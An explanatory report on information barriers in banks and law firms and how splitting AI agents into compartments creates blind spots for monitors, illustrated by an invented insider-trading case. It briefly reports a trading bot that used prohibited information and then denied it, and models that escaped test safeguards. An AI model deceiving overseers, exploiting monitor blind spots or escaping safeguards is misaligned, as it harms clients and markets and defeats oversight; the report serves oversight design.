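# Confidentiality walls and safety oversight in multi-agent AI deployments

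## Why a barrier can hide wrongdoing from the people who must detect it

An information barrier is a set of rules and controls, such as locked doors and software restrictions, that stop information held by one part of an organisation from reaching another. Banks use barriers to separate staff who advise companies on mergers from staff who trade shares. Law firms use them when one lawyer has confidential information about a client and a colleague represents that client's opponent. Lawyers often call a barrier an "ethical wall", and "Chinese wall" is an older term. In 2012 the US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described brokerage firms that tracked which employees had opened confidential files and checked who had key cards and network access for sensitive areas.

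Firms have barriers because of both law and contracts. US brokers and investment advisers must keep policies reasonably designed to prevent misuse of material nonpublic information (MNPI), which is information not known to the public that would matter to an investor deciding whether to trade. This duty applies even if nobody trades on the information, according to *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (Michael, Griswold and colleagues, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Skadden. A non-disclosure agreement may also forbid a bank from profiting in any way from what a client has told it, and data licences and joint-venture agreements can contain similar terms.

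Each side of a barrier is a compartment, which consists of people or AI agents who may share information with each other, and their data. The overseer is the person, team or program responsible for noticing when the organisation does harm. The barrier can make this difficult because the evidence may be split between compartments.

AI systems now raise the same difficulty. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, defines a multi-agent system as one with several agents that can affect what each other does or knows. In a multi-agent deployment, several such agents share a task, each with its own role, data and tools.

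### A bank with two agents and a monitor

Suppose a bank runs an advisory agent for its merger team and a trading agent for a fund it manages. The advisory agent's files contain a client's secret plan to take over another company, the target, at $28 a share. The target's shares trade at $20, and the client will announce the offer on Thursday. Neither agent can open the other's files or message the other, but both can use the bank's research library.

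On Monday morning the advisory agent opens the deal file, requests a new valuation of the target from the library and drafts a paper for the client's board. That afternoon the trading agent reads the library's list of new requests, compares the target with similar companies and buys 50,000 of its shares. If the fund sells at the offer price after the announcement, it makes $400,000.

The bank also has a monitor, an automated overseer that reads the messages or actions of AI agents and flags or blocks some of them. If the monitor reads only the trading log, it finds a modest purchase with a plausible reason. The advisory log contains no trades. Together, the two logs show that the bank held secret information about the target, that a trace of it left the merger team, and that the trading agent bought the shares a few hours after reading that trace. This is cross-compartment harm, which is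 visible only when someone combines information or actions from two or more compartments.

The example is invented, and Michael and colleagues knew of no reported case, as of July 2026, involving insider trading by or through an AI model, but its parts are more realistic. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) uses the term "agentic finance" for markets in which AI systems take part in processing information, supporting decisions, monitoring or executing trades, which covers all three programs in the example. Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs are looking to AI agents to help spot trading misconduct, according to Bloomberg Law's *Deutsche Bank, Goldman Look to AI to Flag Trader Misconduct* (2026). Barclays has a research system that inspects AI agents and flags those about to do something risky, according to Mannix's *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (2026).

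It is harder to say how many banks have agents that work together. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to discount claims about adoption, partly because the industry has no clear definition of an agent. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that, in mid-2026, most had multiple agents but rarely connected them on purpose. One exception was coding tools that start their own helper agents. Office agents working for different people also came into contact by accident through shared documents, calendars or code. The research library in the example is this kind of accidental link, and a bank could have one without deciding to build a multi-agent system.

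### Why and how organisations partition AI agents

Client confidentiality is the reason closest to the example. Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, imagines a sales trader who asks a bank's internal AI tool to summarise the bank's recent activity in a listed share. The tool reports the trading volume and adds that the merger team expects to sign a deal to sell that company next Wednesday. The leak happens because engineers connected the tool to files that its users had no right to see, not because anyone attacked it. Shen recommends a separate version of the tool for each division. Michael and colleagues warn that a similar accident can happen between two clients of the same team. If agents load documents from several live deals into one knowledge base, the model may retrieve or infer one client's secrets while working for another.

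Protecting personal data is another reason for barriers. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes OpenClaw, a personal assistant that can serve several people through different messaging channels but keeps one shared memory. Health details from a private conversation could surface when a manager asks about scheduling. The paper proposes splitting the assistant into four agents, each with its own memory files, transcripts and search index. The rules allow questions in four of the twelve possible directions between agents, and the personal agent may not tell the others why its user is unavailable.

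Companies also partition agents to protect trade secrets. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents, treats each agent as opaque. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* explains that this lets agents cooperate without revealing their memory, proprietary logic or tools. An overseer at one company therefore sees what a partner company's agent sent but little of what led to it. Reid and colleagues add that each company's logs and monitoring stay within that company unless the companies build something to join them.

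Banks also use barriers for security, to protect themselves from their own agents. In 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped their test safeguards and gained access to systems at other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Several US banks responded by restricting their internal agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They limited the credentials and systems available to each agent, blocked access to passwords and records, and kept test environments separate from daily operations.

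Giving one agent everything and instructing it to be discreet is unreliable, though it would be cheaper than separating the information. Reid and colleagues explain that developers train most language models to talk to one user at a time, so a model serving several has no dependable way to track which facts belong to whom. Engineers therefore withhold information from each agent by storing documents separately for each deal or client, sometimes with separate encryption, and giving the agent access only to its own store. They also give it a fresh working memory for each client or task. *PiSAs* (2026), a test of privacy in systems with several users, includes a simple design in which each agent sees only its own user's data and learns the rest only if another agent reveals it.

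A full log of the advisory agent's work contains the name of the target, so anyone who can read the log knows about the deal. To maintain its barrier, a bank has to restrict the log as well as the deal file, but overseers rely on logs. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, recommends recording what data an agent opened, what it passed on and under which policy, because such records support both detection and later investigation. The risks listed by FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, include agents that disclose sensitive information as they work across datasets and agents whose many steps are hard to trace afterwards, as summarised in Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*. Splitting the logs by compartment reduces the risk of disclosure but makes the agents' steps harder to trace.

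Partitioning also divides responsibility. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, accept that separate roles are sometimes necessary for intellectual property, regulatory or security reasons. They point out that an agent with a narrow instruction usually lacks information about the wider task and its consequences, and that a reviewing agent may check one output without assessing the whole course of action.

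### Leaks, blind spots and the overseer as a route

Three failures are easy to run together here. They need different remedies, and the remedy for one can cause another.

A leak occurs when information crosses the barrier. Reid and colleagues call the AI version context leakage, in which data that a system handles for one person or client turns up in its work for another. Agents that exchange free text are especially prone to it, because the receiving agent cannot distinguish what the sender included on purpose from what it should have removed. The leak in the bank example is subtler. The advisory agent's request for a valuation contained no secret, so a filter searching for confidential words would have let it through. But the request gave the deal away by showing that somebody at the bank suddenly wanted to know what the target was worth.

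A blind spot occurs when the overseer sees too little to recognise harm. Better record-keeping inside each compartment does not fix this. Even if both logs in the example were complete and accurate, a monitor confined to one of them would have no good reason to object. Reid and colleagues describe the general condition, in which planning and decisions are spread over several agents and no single log contains the whole chain. How much an overseer could work out from one side is partly a mathematical question, and it depends on how much the harmful case changes what that side contains.

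The obvious way to remove a blind spot is to let the overseer read both logs, but the overseer can then carry information across the wall, which is the remaining failure. This risk existed before AI. CU Times (2012) reported that SEC examiners found that a senior executive at some brokerage firms could have access to one unit's secret information while supervising another unit able to profit from it, with few if any restrictions or checks. Many financial firms let a small compliance unit, called the control room, see information from both sides, and describe its members as "above the wall".

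An automated monitor above the wall can reveal secrets just by blocking a trade. Suppose it blocks the purchase of the target's shares but allows purchases of shares in similar companies. The trading agent, and the people who run it, can now guess that the bank has confidential business with the target. If the monitor allows the trade to avoid giving that hint, it fails to prevent the harm. It could instead report the trade only to someone above the wall, which keeps the secret, but the report may come too late to stop the purchase.

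### Harm by an agent, by a user, or by nobody in particular

The purchase of the target's shares could have come about in several ways, and the overseer would need different evidence for each.

Either agent may be at fault. The advisory agent might have placed its request in the library as a signal, or the trading agent might have used information its instructions prohibited it from using. Michael and colleagues mention a 2023 British demonstration in which a trading bot used prohibited information and then denied it. An overseer who suspects wrongdoing by an agent will want to see its instructions and any record of its reasoning, as well as its trades.

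The fault may also lie with a user who directs several agents. An employee with access to both of the bank's agents might ask the advisory agent for a calendar of next week's announcements, apparently to plan staffing, and later tell the trading agent to buy shares in a company on that calendar. Each request is reasonable on its own. Because the employee carried the information, a monitor that watched every channel between the agents would find nothing. To catch this, the overseer must be able to see that one person gave both instructions. Reid and colleagues note that this can fail because agents often act through a shared account that the logs do not tie to any individual.

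The harm may also be unintended. The trading agent may have found, in months of past data, that shares tend to rise after someone requests a valuation from the library. It could have done so without identifying the cause or breaking any instruction. The advisory agent needed the valuation and requested it in the normal way. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that emerges from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Searching for a guilty agent would be pointless here, and the bank would do better to hide the library's request list from the trading agent. The bank would probably need to compare many trades with many deals before it noticed the pattern, since one lucky purchase proves very little.

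### The kinds of evidence

No single source of evidence covers the whole problem. Rules describe what firms must do, and examination reports describe what inspectors found at the firms they visited. Court cases give far more detail, but only about wrongdoing that somebody detected. Trading records can contain signs of misconduct that never reached court, though they seldom show who told whom.

There is less evidence about AI agents, and it is more artificial. Formal results set limits on what any overseer can detect, but only if the real system fits their assumptions. In experiments with language models, researchers plant the harm themselves and so know the right answer, which a bank's compliance staff never do. Documentation of AI systems in use lists what an overseer can open, but not what a busy overseer would notice. Engineers have also built prototypes that check for harm across a barrier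 while revealing little. These show that such a check can run, but not that it would still work in a bank full of people with a reason to get around it.

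## How financial firms watch both sides of a barrier

Banks had to oversee both sides of an information barrier long before they had AI agents. Many rely on a control room, which checks trading and research on one side against confidential deals on the other. US law requires firms to police their barriers and protects firms whose barriers work. Both are reasons to have a control room, although the law does not require one by name.

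### The duty to build a barrier and police it

In 1988, after several insider trading scandals, the US Congress passed a law that made securities firms responsible for controlling inside information. One part, now section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, covers broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Another part, section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act, covers firms that manage investments or give advice on them. Both sections require firms to have policies against misuse of MNPI. Section 204A requires an adviser to "establish, maintain, and enforce" those policies.

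The 1988 law requires firms to enforce their procedures, and a firm can face a case over inadequate procedures even when the SEC identifies no improper trades. *Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2025), a chapter of a legal treatise, cites one such case, which the SEC brought and settled in 2008 against the firm Chanin Capital. The law does not list the procedures a firm needs, but a congressional report on the bill gave examples. Firms could limit access to sensitive files, train their staff, restrict or monitor trading in securities about which employees held MNPI, and watch the accounts of the firm and its employees. Congress evidently expected firms to monitor activity as well as restrict access to information.

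FINRA's Rule 3110, on supervision, requires a firm to review trades in its own and its employees' accounts for signs of insider trading, and to promptly investigate any that look like violations. Firms with investment banking businesses must report those investigations to FINRA every quarter. Rule 2241 requires firms to insulate analysts who publish research on shares from pressure by investment bankers, who may want a flattering report on a client. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles FINRA Charges for Violations of Research Rules* describes a case in which FINRA alleged that a firm had no such barrier and that its bankers had suggested that analysts help to win banking clients. The firm accepted a censure and a $100,000 fine.

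### Why a working barrier protects the firm

A bank is a single legal person. If the law treated it as knowing everything that any of its employees knew, the bank in the earlier example would have to stop its fund from buying the target's shares as soon as the merger team learned of the takeover. A large bank with many deals under way could hardly trade at all.

US law avoids this by focusing on what the people who decided to trade knew. Under Rule 10b5-1, a trade is "on the basis of" MNPI if the person making it was aware of the information at the time (eCFR). A firm has a defence if it can prove that the individual who made the investment decision was unaware of the information and that the firm had reasonable policies to keep such decisions free of it (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). The idea predates the rule. Sacks and Blau quote a 1983 letter in which John Shad, then chairman of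 the SEC, told Congress that a firm with an effective wall would not be liable for trades on one side because of inside information held on the other.

The bank therefore has a legal interest in keeping its traders ignorant, and it can easily lose the defence. One careless email to a trader defeats the first condition, and a wall that exists only in a manual is unlikely to satisfy the second. The control room has to be secretive with the trading desk for the same reason. If compliance staff tell a trader why a purchase worries them, they may create the awareness that the barrier was supposed to prevent.

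Sadeghi and Riely (2022) describe a stricter rule for takeovers, Rule 14e-3. It covers tender offers, in which a buyer offers to purchase shares directly from the target's shareholders. The rule applies to anyone who has material information about the offer and knows, or has reason to know, that it is nonpublic and came directly or indirectly from the buyer, the target or someone acting for them. The SEC does not have to show that anyone received a personal benefit for passing the information on. This rule too has an exception for firms whose decision-makers did not know the information and whose policies were reasonable.

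In the European Union, Article 9 of the Market Abuse Regulation offers similar protection but requires more people to be unaware of the inside information. The firm's arrangements must effectively ensure that neither the person who decided on the trade nor anyone who may have influenced the decision had that information. The firm must also not have encouraged the trade. A European bank could lose its protection if a head of trading who knew about a deal steered the desk, even if the trader knew nothing. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU. The conduct rules of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also let a firm withhold information held in one part of its business from another part. Where one of those rules depends on what the firm knows, the FCA does not count knowledge that a proper barrier kept from the individuals involved.

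Legislators and regulators wrote these rules with human traders in mind. Rule 10b5-1 refers to the "individual making the investment decision", and it is not obvious who that is when a trading agent picks the shares. A bank relying on the defence would probably have to show what the agent had read, which in the earlier example included the research library's list of new requests.

### A deal's passage through the control room

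*Protecting Firm and Client Information* (Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards, 2020), an outline for an industry seminar, describes three lines of defence. Bankers and traders are the first, because they notice when they have received secret information. The second is the control room, which gathers that information from across the firm and maintains the lists of affected securities. The third is legal, compliance and risk staff. The control room can therefore watch only for secrets that someone has reported to it.

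Suppose human bankers are advising, without agents, on the secret takeover from the earlier example. They must first report the deal. Barrack and colleagues' list of typical triggers starts with a client's request for a specific proposal, well before a contract is signed. A report may also be needed when a derivatives salesperson learns a company's unannounced earnings while arranging a currency contract, a lender sees confidential forecasts, or an analyst is about to make a rating change that could move the share price.

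Control room staff then decide whether the information is material, a judgment that people may later assess with hindsight. Pinedo's *Good Walls, Better Compliance*, a law firm's summary of the SEC staff's views, urges firms to record the reasons for each decision, including decisions that a deal is immaterial. The SEC staff also disliked blanket exclusions, such as treating every offering of investment-grade securities as immaterial.

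If the takeover is material, the control room adds the target to the watch list, which some firms call the grey list, and records the date and reason. The list is secret and covers securities about which the firm has, or expects to have, MNPI. Sacks and Blau explain that adding a security to the list generally doesn't affect sales and trading, except for people who hold the information. The fund's traders can keep buying the target's shares, and very few people know that anyone is watching their trades.

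Surveillance staff now compare the list with the firm's trading and research. A large purchase of the target's shares shortly after the deal team opened its files is an obvious warning sign, but someone with inside information can also profit through options, swaps or other contracts tied to the shares. A summary by the law firm Proskauer describes searches for subtler patterns, such as an account that is new, has never traded the stock before, trades in several companies on the list, or has an unusually large part of its money in them. After the deal is announced, staff can look back at who traded beforehand. Barrack and colleagues note that SEC staff wanted these lookbacks to include securities of companies the firm did not represent, since employees can also pick up secrets from outside the firm.

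This comparison fails if the surveillance staff lack one of the two things they need to compare. At Goldman Sachs, research analysts discussed trading ideas with traders at weekly meetings called huddles. According to Barrack and colleagues' account of an SEC order from April 2012, nobody told the trade surveillance staff which shares came up at a huddle. The SEC found hundreds of cases in which an analyst changed a share's rating within five business days of discussing it at a huddle. Goldman's surveillance software eventually ignored suspicious trades that made less than $650,000, so it would have ignored the trade in the earlier example, which made $400,000.

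When a comparison produces an alert, the investigator cannot ask the trader whether they knew about the takeover, because the question would reveal it. Even a neutral question about one purchase gives a hint. A careful investigator would start with records they can check without the desk knowing, such as the names of people on the deal, file-access logs, emails and the trader's past dealings in the share. If the trader has to explain a trade, the investigator could ask about several at once so that the target company does not stand out.

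The investigator also has to keep a record of the investigation. Sacks and Blau say it should include at least the security, the start date, the accounts involved and a summary of the outcome. Proskauer reports that SEC staff also wanted the reason for closing the alert, and objected when firms closed alerts without independent confirmation. The staff expected investigators to check whether an account had traded in several securities that pointed to one source, had built up its position over time, or had traded in step with the deal's progress.

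At some point the control room may move the target to the restricted list, which staff can see. The bank then limits some activities in the target's shares, which may include trading for its own account, recommending them to customers and letting employees buy them. A natural time to do this is when the deal is publicly announced. Restricting the shares earlier stops more trades but lets traders infer that something may be happening. Sacks and Blau mention other reasons for a restriction, including trading rules that apply during an offering and avoiding the appearance of impropriety, so a company's presence on the list does not always mean a secret deal. How much traders can infer from it depends partly on how often the bank uses the list for those other reasons.

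### Crossing the wall and sitting above it

Sometimes the merger team needs help from the other side of the barrier, such as a trader's opinion on how the market would receive a large sale of new shares to pay for the takeover. The bank can bring that trader inside through a wall-crossing, which gives a named person confidential information for a stated purpose. According to Barrack and colleagues, the usual controls include getting compliance's approval beforehand and having the trader's supervisor make the approach. The bank keeps a written record of the crossing, and the trader can no longer deal freely in the shares.

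This record lets surveillance staff see exactly who learned the secret and when, so they can look closely at that person's later trades. It is harder to decide when to stop treating the trader as an insider, because deals can drag on or end without an announcement, and the trader will still remember them. Pinedo mentions firms that wait a set period before lifting the restrictions.

Banks also bring outsiders over the wall when they quietly ask a few investors whether they would buy a planned share issue, since those investors then know that it is coming. Proskauer describes firms that contacted only investors they had approved in advance, shortly before the public announcement, and limited what they disclosed. Most of these firms kept a log of the contacts. A bank's own surveillance is less useful for monitoring these investors, who can trade through another broker.

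People above the wall need no separate crossing for each deal. Besides the control room, some firms give this status to senior managers, research staff or the syndicate desk, which organises sales of new securities. Senior managers pose a risk that control room staff mostly do not, because they may be responsible for the profits of a trading business. Mondaq's *Preventing Misuse of Material Information by BDs* reports that SEC staff were concerned about poor documentation of the MNPI that such executives received. An executive could let this information influence trading without naming the target company, for example by telling a desk to take more risk in the target's industry, and the instruction would look like ordinary management.

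Computer staff, operations staff and credit officers often see confidential information because they run a deal team's systems or process its transactions, even though they may not belong to the team. Even a complete list of the bankers on a deal can therefore leave out people who know about it.

### What examiners found at 19 firms in 2012

In September 2012 the SEC's examination staff published a review of information barriers at 19 broker-dealers. Shearman & Sterling (2012) called it the first comprehensive statement of the SEC's views on these controls in more than two decades. The SEC examined six of the largest firms. The New York Stock Exchange and FINRA examined the other 13, and FINRA's group included smaller firms that focused on private sales of shares by listed companies. The report was not legal authority, but Shearman & Sterling warned that later examiners might treat it as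 the standard.

The staff saw progress since a 1990 review. Firms had more formal training, kept better records of wall-crossings and gave compliance staff a much larger role in deciding what went on the watch list. One practice the staff considered effective was sorting MNPI by source or type and designing separate surveillance reports for each. News of a private share sale, for example, might lead someone to bet on a fall in the price, while news of a takeover would lead them to buy. Some firms also extended their checks to loans, credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against a borrower's default) and the components of pooled funds.

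The staff also approved of technical controls. Proskauer's summary mentions systems that opened deal files only to approved team members, bans on remote log-ins and computers that could not copy files to removable storage. Pinedo notes that the staff favoured systems that notified the control room automatically. Such notices are useful because they do not depend on a banker remembering to call.

The SEC reported a significant amount of informal, undocumented contact between groups that held material nonpublic information and groups with sales and trading responsibilities, both inside and outside the firm. Firms considered these conversations too numerous to record, so they relied on general prohibitions and on employees to report themselves. If information leaked in one of these conversations, an investigator would find it hard to trace the leak.

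Formal crossings had problems as well. Some firms recorded that a trader had received MNPI but did no focused check of the trading that followed. The review also found the loosely controlled above-the-wall executives described earlier.

Many of the other faults left the control room short of information:

- Deal teams sometimes reported late, and some firms waited for a client's formal appointment before listing a deal. The bankers could know the secret well before anyone began to watch for its misuse.
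- No firm said that it could detect a confidentiality agreement made orally or by email without notice to the control room.
- Some firms stopped monitoring a deal once it became public, though their bankers were still working on it and could learn more. Others had no way to spot a deal that had left the database and later come back to life.
- At some firms, surveillance did not cover customers' accounts or affiliated asset managers. Some also missed secrets that arrived from outside investment banking, for instance through an employee who sat on a company's board.

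Firms gave support staff too little attention. Some did not review the emails of their compliance and computer staff, who may see secrets from many deals. Others checked who sent and received messages but not the contents, or left internal chat rooms unmonitored. Examiners found support groups with no physical barrier around them and confidential areas with glass walls. Virtual data rooms, the websites where parties to a deal share documents, logged who opened each document, but firms did not always keep the logs after the deal closed.

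AI agents would make some of these faults easier to fix. A bank can make its software notify the control room whenever an agent opens a new deal file, and it can keep every message between agents, which it could never do with employees' spoken conversations. Other faults would remain. Somebody would still have to decide what is material, review the trades after a crossing and supervise the people who maintain the system. An engineer with access to every agent's log would be in much the same position as the computer staff whose emails nobody read.

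The review is good evidence of whether controls exist. Examiners can find out whether a firm has a list, when the control room added a company to it and whether anyone recorded the outcome of an alert, but they cannot count the secrets passed in unrecorded conversations. Where a firm had written only that it had reviewed a trade, the staff could not assess how good that review was. Pinedo describes the practices as "believed to be effective", and the evidence supports little more than that, because "effective" here does not mean that anyone measured a fall in insider trading.

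The published summary is also weak evidence of how common each fault was. The 19 firms were not a random sample of the industry, and phrases such as "some broker-dealers" could mean two firms or ten. The summary is still useful for designing an overseer, because it shows that these faults occurred at regulated firms, several of them very large, more than twenty years after Congress imposed the duty.

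### Findings since 2012

The staff planned to keep reviewing the areas where they had found informal practices, according to Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough*. Later public findings have been piecemeal, many of them in orders against individual firms. The orders give more detail than an examination summary, but they describe firms that the SEC had already decided to pursue.

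A 2014 order against Wells Fargo Advisors concerned a broker who learned from a customer that a private equity firm planned to buy Burger King. The broker traded on the news and made $175,000. Barrack and colleagues doubt that any barrier could have stopped a customer from telling a broker a secret, so the bank had to rely mainly on detection. After the deal was announced, compliance staff noticed that the broker had traded within ten days of the announcement and worked in Burger King's home city, but they closed the review without investigating further. Several compliance groups had looked at the trading but failed to coordinate. In effect, the department had compartmentalized its own knowledge with no confidentiality reason to do so. The firm also had a backlog of up to ten months in its lookback reviews and kept no records of those that ended with no findings.

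In a 2016 order, the SEC faulted Deutsche Bank's written policy. The bank prohibited analysts from sharing "research in process", but its definition applied only once an analyst had definitely decided to publish and had a developed thesis, so analysts could discuss an idea with favoured customers while still drafting the report. The bank also treated a change in an earnings estimate as material only if it exceeded 10%, a threshold the SEC considered too high. An automated monitor that applied these definitions perfectly would have missed the same disclosures.

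Mizuho Securities put its information barrier in the wrong place. One trading desk handled companies' purchases of their own shares and told another desk the size and price limits of each day's orders. Sales traders at the second desk passed the information to customers. A barrier between bankers and traders did not separate the two desks, because both were on the "public side", the part of a firm that is not supposed to receive material nonpublic information routinely. After learning of the SEC's investigation, Mizuho cut off the second desk's access and moved the buyback business to a private-side desk. It paid a $1.25 million penalty in 2018.

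The SEC's examination staff also reported in a 2022 risk alert that some investment advisers lacked adequate policies for MNPI that might come from purchased datasets, paid industry consultants or well-connected investors in the advisers' own funds. For brokers, FINRA's *2024 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* presents findings noted at "some—but not all—member firms", again without giving a rate.

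The basic method has changed little. Sacks and Blau, whose chapter is current to August 2025, still describe watch lists, restricted lists, recorded crossings and trade surveillance, and still rely on the 2012 review for what examiners look for. But firms now try to control a wider range of information. Regulators and banks increasingly want barriers around all confidential information, whether or not it would move a share price, because careless handling can also break privacy rules or drive clients away. Checking trades against a watch list does little to detect this kind of misuse, because someone who misuses a client's secret may never place a trade.

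## How law firms check for conflicts without sharing client secrets

A bank can defend a trade by proving that the trader did not know what the merger team knew, but a law firm usually cannot defend a conflict that way. The official comment on Minnesota's conduct rules, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, treats a firm as "essentially one lawyer" for the purposes of loyalty to clients. If one lawyer cannot take a case because of a duty to a client, normally no colleague can take it either, a rule lawyers call imputation. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Mid engagement conflicts lateral hires firm mergers* (2020) notes that the rule treats a firm of 1,500 lawyers like a firm of three, so a partner's conflict in San Francisco also binds partners in Boston and Miami.

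A barrier inside a law firm, which American lawyers call a screen, is therefore an exception that the firm has to justify. This is partly because clients expect loyalty as well as secrecy. A company facing a lawsuit does not want its own law firm to run the case against it, even if the two teams share no secrets.

### What the American rules allow

The American Bar Association, a national body for lawyers, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct. The rules take effect only when a state adopts them, and states often change them. *Rule 1.6* requires lawyers to keep information about a client's case confidential unless the client consents or an exception applies. It also requires reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to that information. Rule 1.7 covers conflicts between current clients, and Rule 1.9 covers duties to former clients.

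The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023) generally treats one lawyer's conflict as a conflict for the whole firm. It makes an exception for a lawyer's personal interests, such as strong political beliefs that would interfere with that lawyer's work on a case but do not affect colleagues. It makes another for a conflict that a lawyer brings from a previous firm. The new firm can take the case if it screens that lawyer in good time, pays them no part of the fee, promptly sends the former client a written description of the screen, and agrees to answer the former client's questions and objections. If the former client asks, the screened lawyer and a partner must also certify compliance at reasonable intervals.

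This makes the former client an overseer of sorts. According to the Texas Center for Legal Ethics' *Texas Disciplinary Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), the notice is meant to let the former client evaluate the screen and comment on it. But the former client sees only a description of the screen and a signed promise, and cannot monitor what passes through it.

The ABA added the exception for newly hired lawyers in 2009. At the time, 12 states already allowed such screens in full and another 12 allowed them in a limited form, according to the ABA's *Materials on House Report 109*. Supporters argued that lawyers now changed firms so often that strict imputation burdened clients and encouraged opponents to seek disqualification as a tactic. They also pointed to Illinois, which had permitted these screens since 1990. Its former chief disciplinary officer reported that none of the 93,000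 complaints filed during her fifteen years in the job alleged a breach of a screen. This is weak evidence that screens work, because a former client would rarely find out about a leak.

Some states remain stricter. The main imputation paragraphs in the Kansas Courts' *Rule 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* and the New Hampshire Courts' *Rule 1.10. Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* include the exception for personal interests but none for screened new hires. Even Illinois allows screens only for lawyers joining a firm. An opinion summarised in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Read Illinois Rule of Professional Conduct 1.10 Imputation of Conflicts of Interest* rules out screening existing members of a firm from each other's conflicts, whereas banks routinely separate their merger teams from their traders.

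The American Bar Association (ABA) is more flexible about people who consult a lawyer but never become clients. Under its *Formal Opinion 492*, a firm can act against such a person if it screens the lawyer who met them, even when that lawyer learned something that could seriously harm them. The firm can rely on the screen only if the lawyer took reasonable measures to avoid hearing more than was necessary to decide whether to take the case. A careful lawyer therefore asks for names before asking for the details of the case. The Law for Lawyers Today's *ABA delivers guidance on reasonable measures* (2024) discusses a 2024 ABA opinion on these measures.

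Rule 5.1 makes a firm's partners responsible for having systems that give reasonable assurance of compliance, and its official comment lists procedures for detecting conflicts among them. Rule 5.3 covers the supervision of nonlawyer assistants. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would extend the comment on California's version of Rule 5.3 to cover assistants' use of AI.

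### Bolkiah v KPMG

English law is more open to barriers in principle. Once a client has left, the only duty that survives is to protect the client's confidential information, according to a 2002 Court of Appeal judgment quoted in NIPC Law's *Confidential Information* (2006). A barrier that stopped the information from spreading would satisfy that duty. The leading case, *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, shows how hard it can be to prove that a barrier works. KPMG was an accountancy firm, but the judges held it to the standard for solicitors because its staff had done solicitors' work, including interviewing witnesses and suggesting ideas for cross-examination.

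Prince Jefri, a brother of the Sultan of Brunei, had chaired the agency that invested the country's reserves. KPMG had audited the agency since 1983. Between 1996 and 1998 the firm also helped the prince with a private lawsuit, under the code name Project Lucy, and learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it for him. The work involved 168 KPMG people and earned the firm about £4.6 million.

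The lawsuit ended in March 1998. That summer Brunei began to investigate large transfers out of the agency's funds and asked KPMG to trace the money. This new job, Project Gemma, was at least partly against the prince's interests. KPMG took it without telling him or asking for his consent.

KPMG built a fairly elaborate barrier. It barred anyone who held confidential information about the prince from the new team. The team had its own file servers and, in London, a room with restricted access in a separate building. KPMG's solicitors held the paper records from Project Lucy, and KPMG deleted the electronic ones from its servers. About 50 people worked on Gemma. Eleven of them had done some work for the prince, though KPMG maintained that none of the 11 knew anything confidential. The solicitors interviewed everyone on the new team. They also contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince,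 all of whom confirmed that they had kept his affairs within their team. The solicitors could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

The Lords still stopped KPMG from continuing with Gemma, although it could go on auditing the agency. Lord Millett gave the main reasons, which the High Court's *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999) quotes at length. He started from the premise that "unless special measures are taken, information moves within a firm". The duty is to keep the information confidential, and reasonable efforts to do so are not enough. Once a former client shows that a firm holds relevant secrets and is acting for someone with opposing interests, the firm must prove there is no real risk of disclosure. Even a small risk counts, unless it is fanciful.

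Lord Millett doubted KPMG's measures partly because so many people were involved and because the membership of both teams kept changing, as staff might join from other projects and later return to them. He thought an effective wall should be an established part of a firm's structure, but KPMG had created this one for a single job and relied on sworn statements from the staff involved. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) notes that he contrasted the permanent barriers in financial firms with KPMG's, which separated staff within one department.

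Lord Hope gave a practical reason for being strict. After a leak it may be very difficult to prove how and when the information got out, or who passed it to whom. If an overseer is unlikely to detect a breach, a court has good reason to demand strong prevention.

### What later courts have accepted

Three months later the High Court read Lord Millett's remarks about improvised walls narrowly. The accountancy firm Robson Rhodes had been helping members of a Lloyd's insurance syndicate to sue their auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster, when it announced a merger with those auditors. Mr Justice Laddie held that the question was "will the barriers work?", regardless of when the firm had built them. He let the merger go ahead, but barred the three remaining people who had worked for the syndicate from sharing premises or having professional contact with anyone involved on the other side of the case,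 though he saw no need to ban social contact.

The undertakings in that case also let the syndicate's members send an independent computer auditor to check that Robson Rhodes had deleted their data. Robson Rhodes would pay for the inspection if the auditor found that the data had not been deleted. The inspection was better evidence than a partner's assurance, and neither side had to show the other its files.

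In the 2002 case *Koch Shipping Inc v Richards Butler (a Firm)*, the Court of Appeal warned that the intensity of litigation could lead courts to treat a theoretical risk as a real one.

The Court of Appeal's *Gus Consulting GmbH v Leboeuf Lamb Greene & Macrae* (2006) involved a failed conflict check. In July 2005 six lawyers moved to the London office of LeBoeuf Lamb, an American firm, and brought with them an arbitration against an investment bank. LeBoeuf's conflict system did not reveal that the bank was a former client, which the firm had advised on Russian business in the late 1990s. The bank noticed and objected, and the firm put up a confidentiality wall in August.

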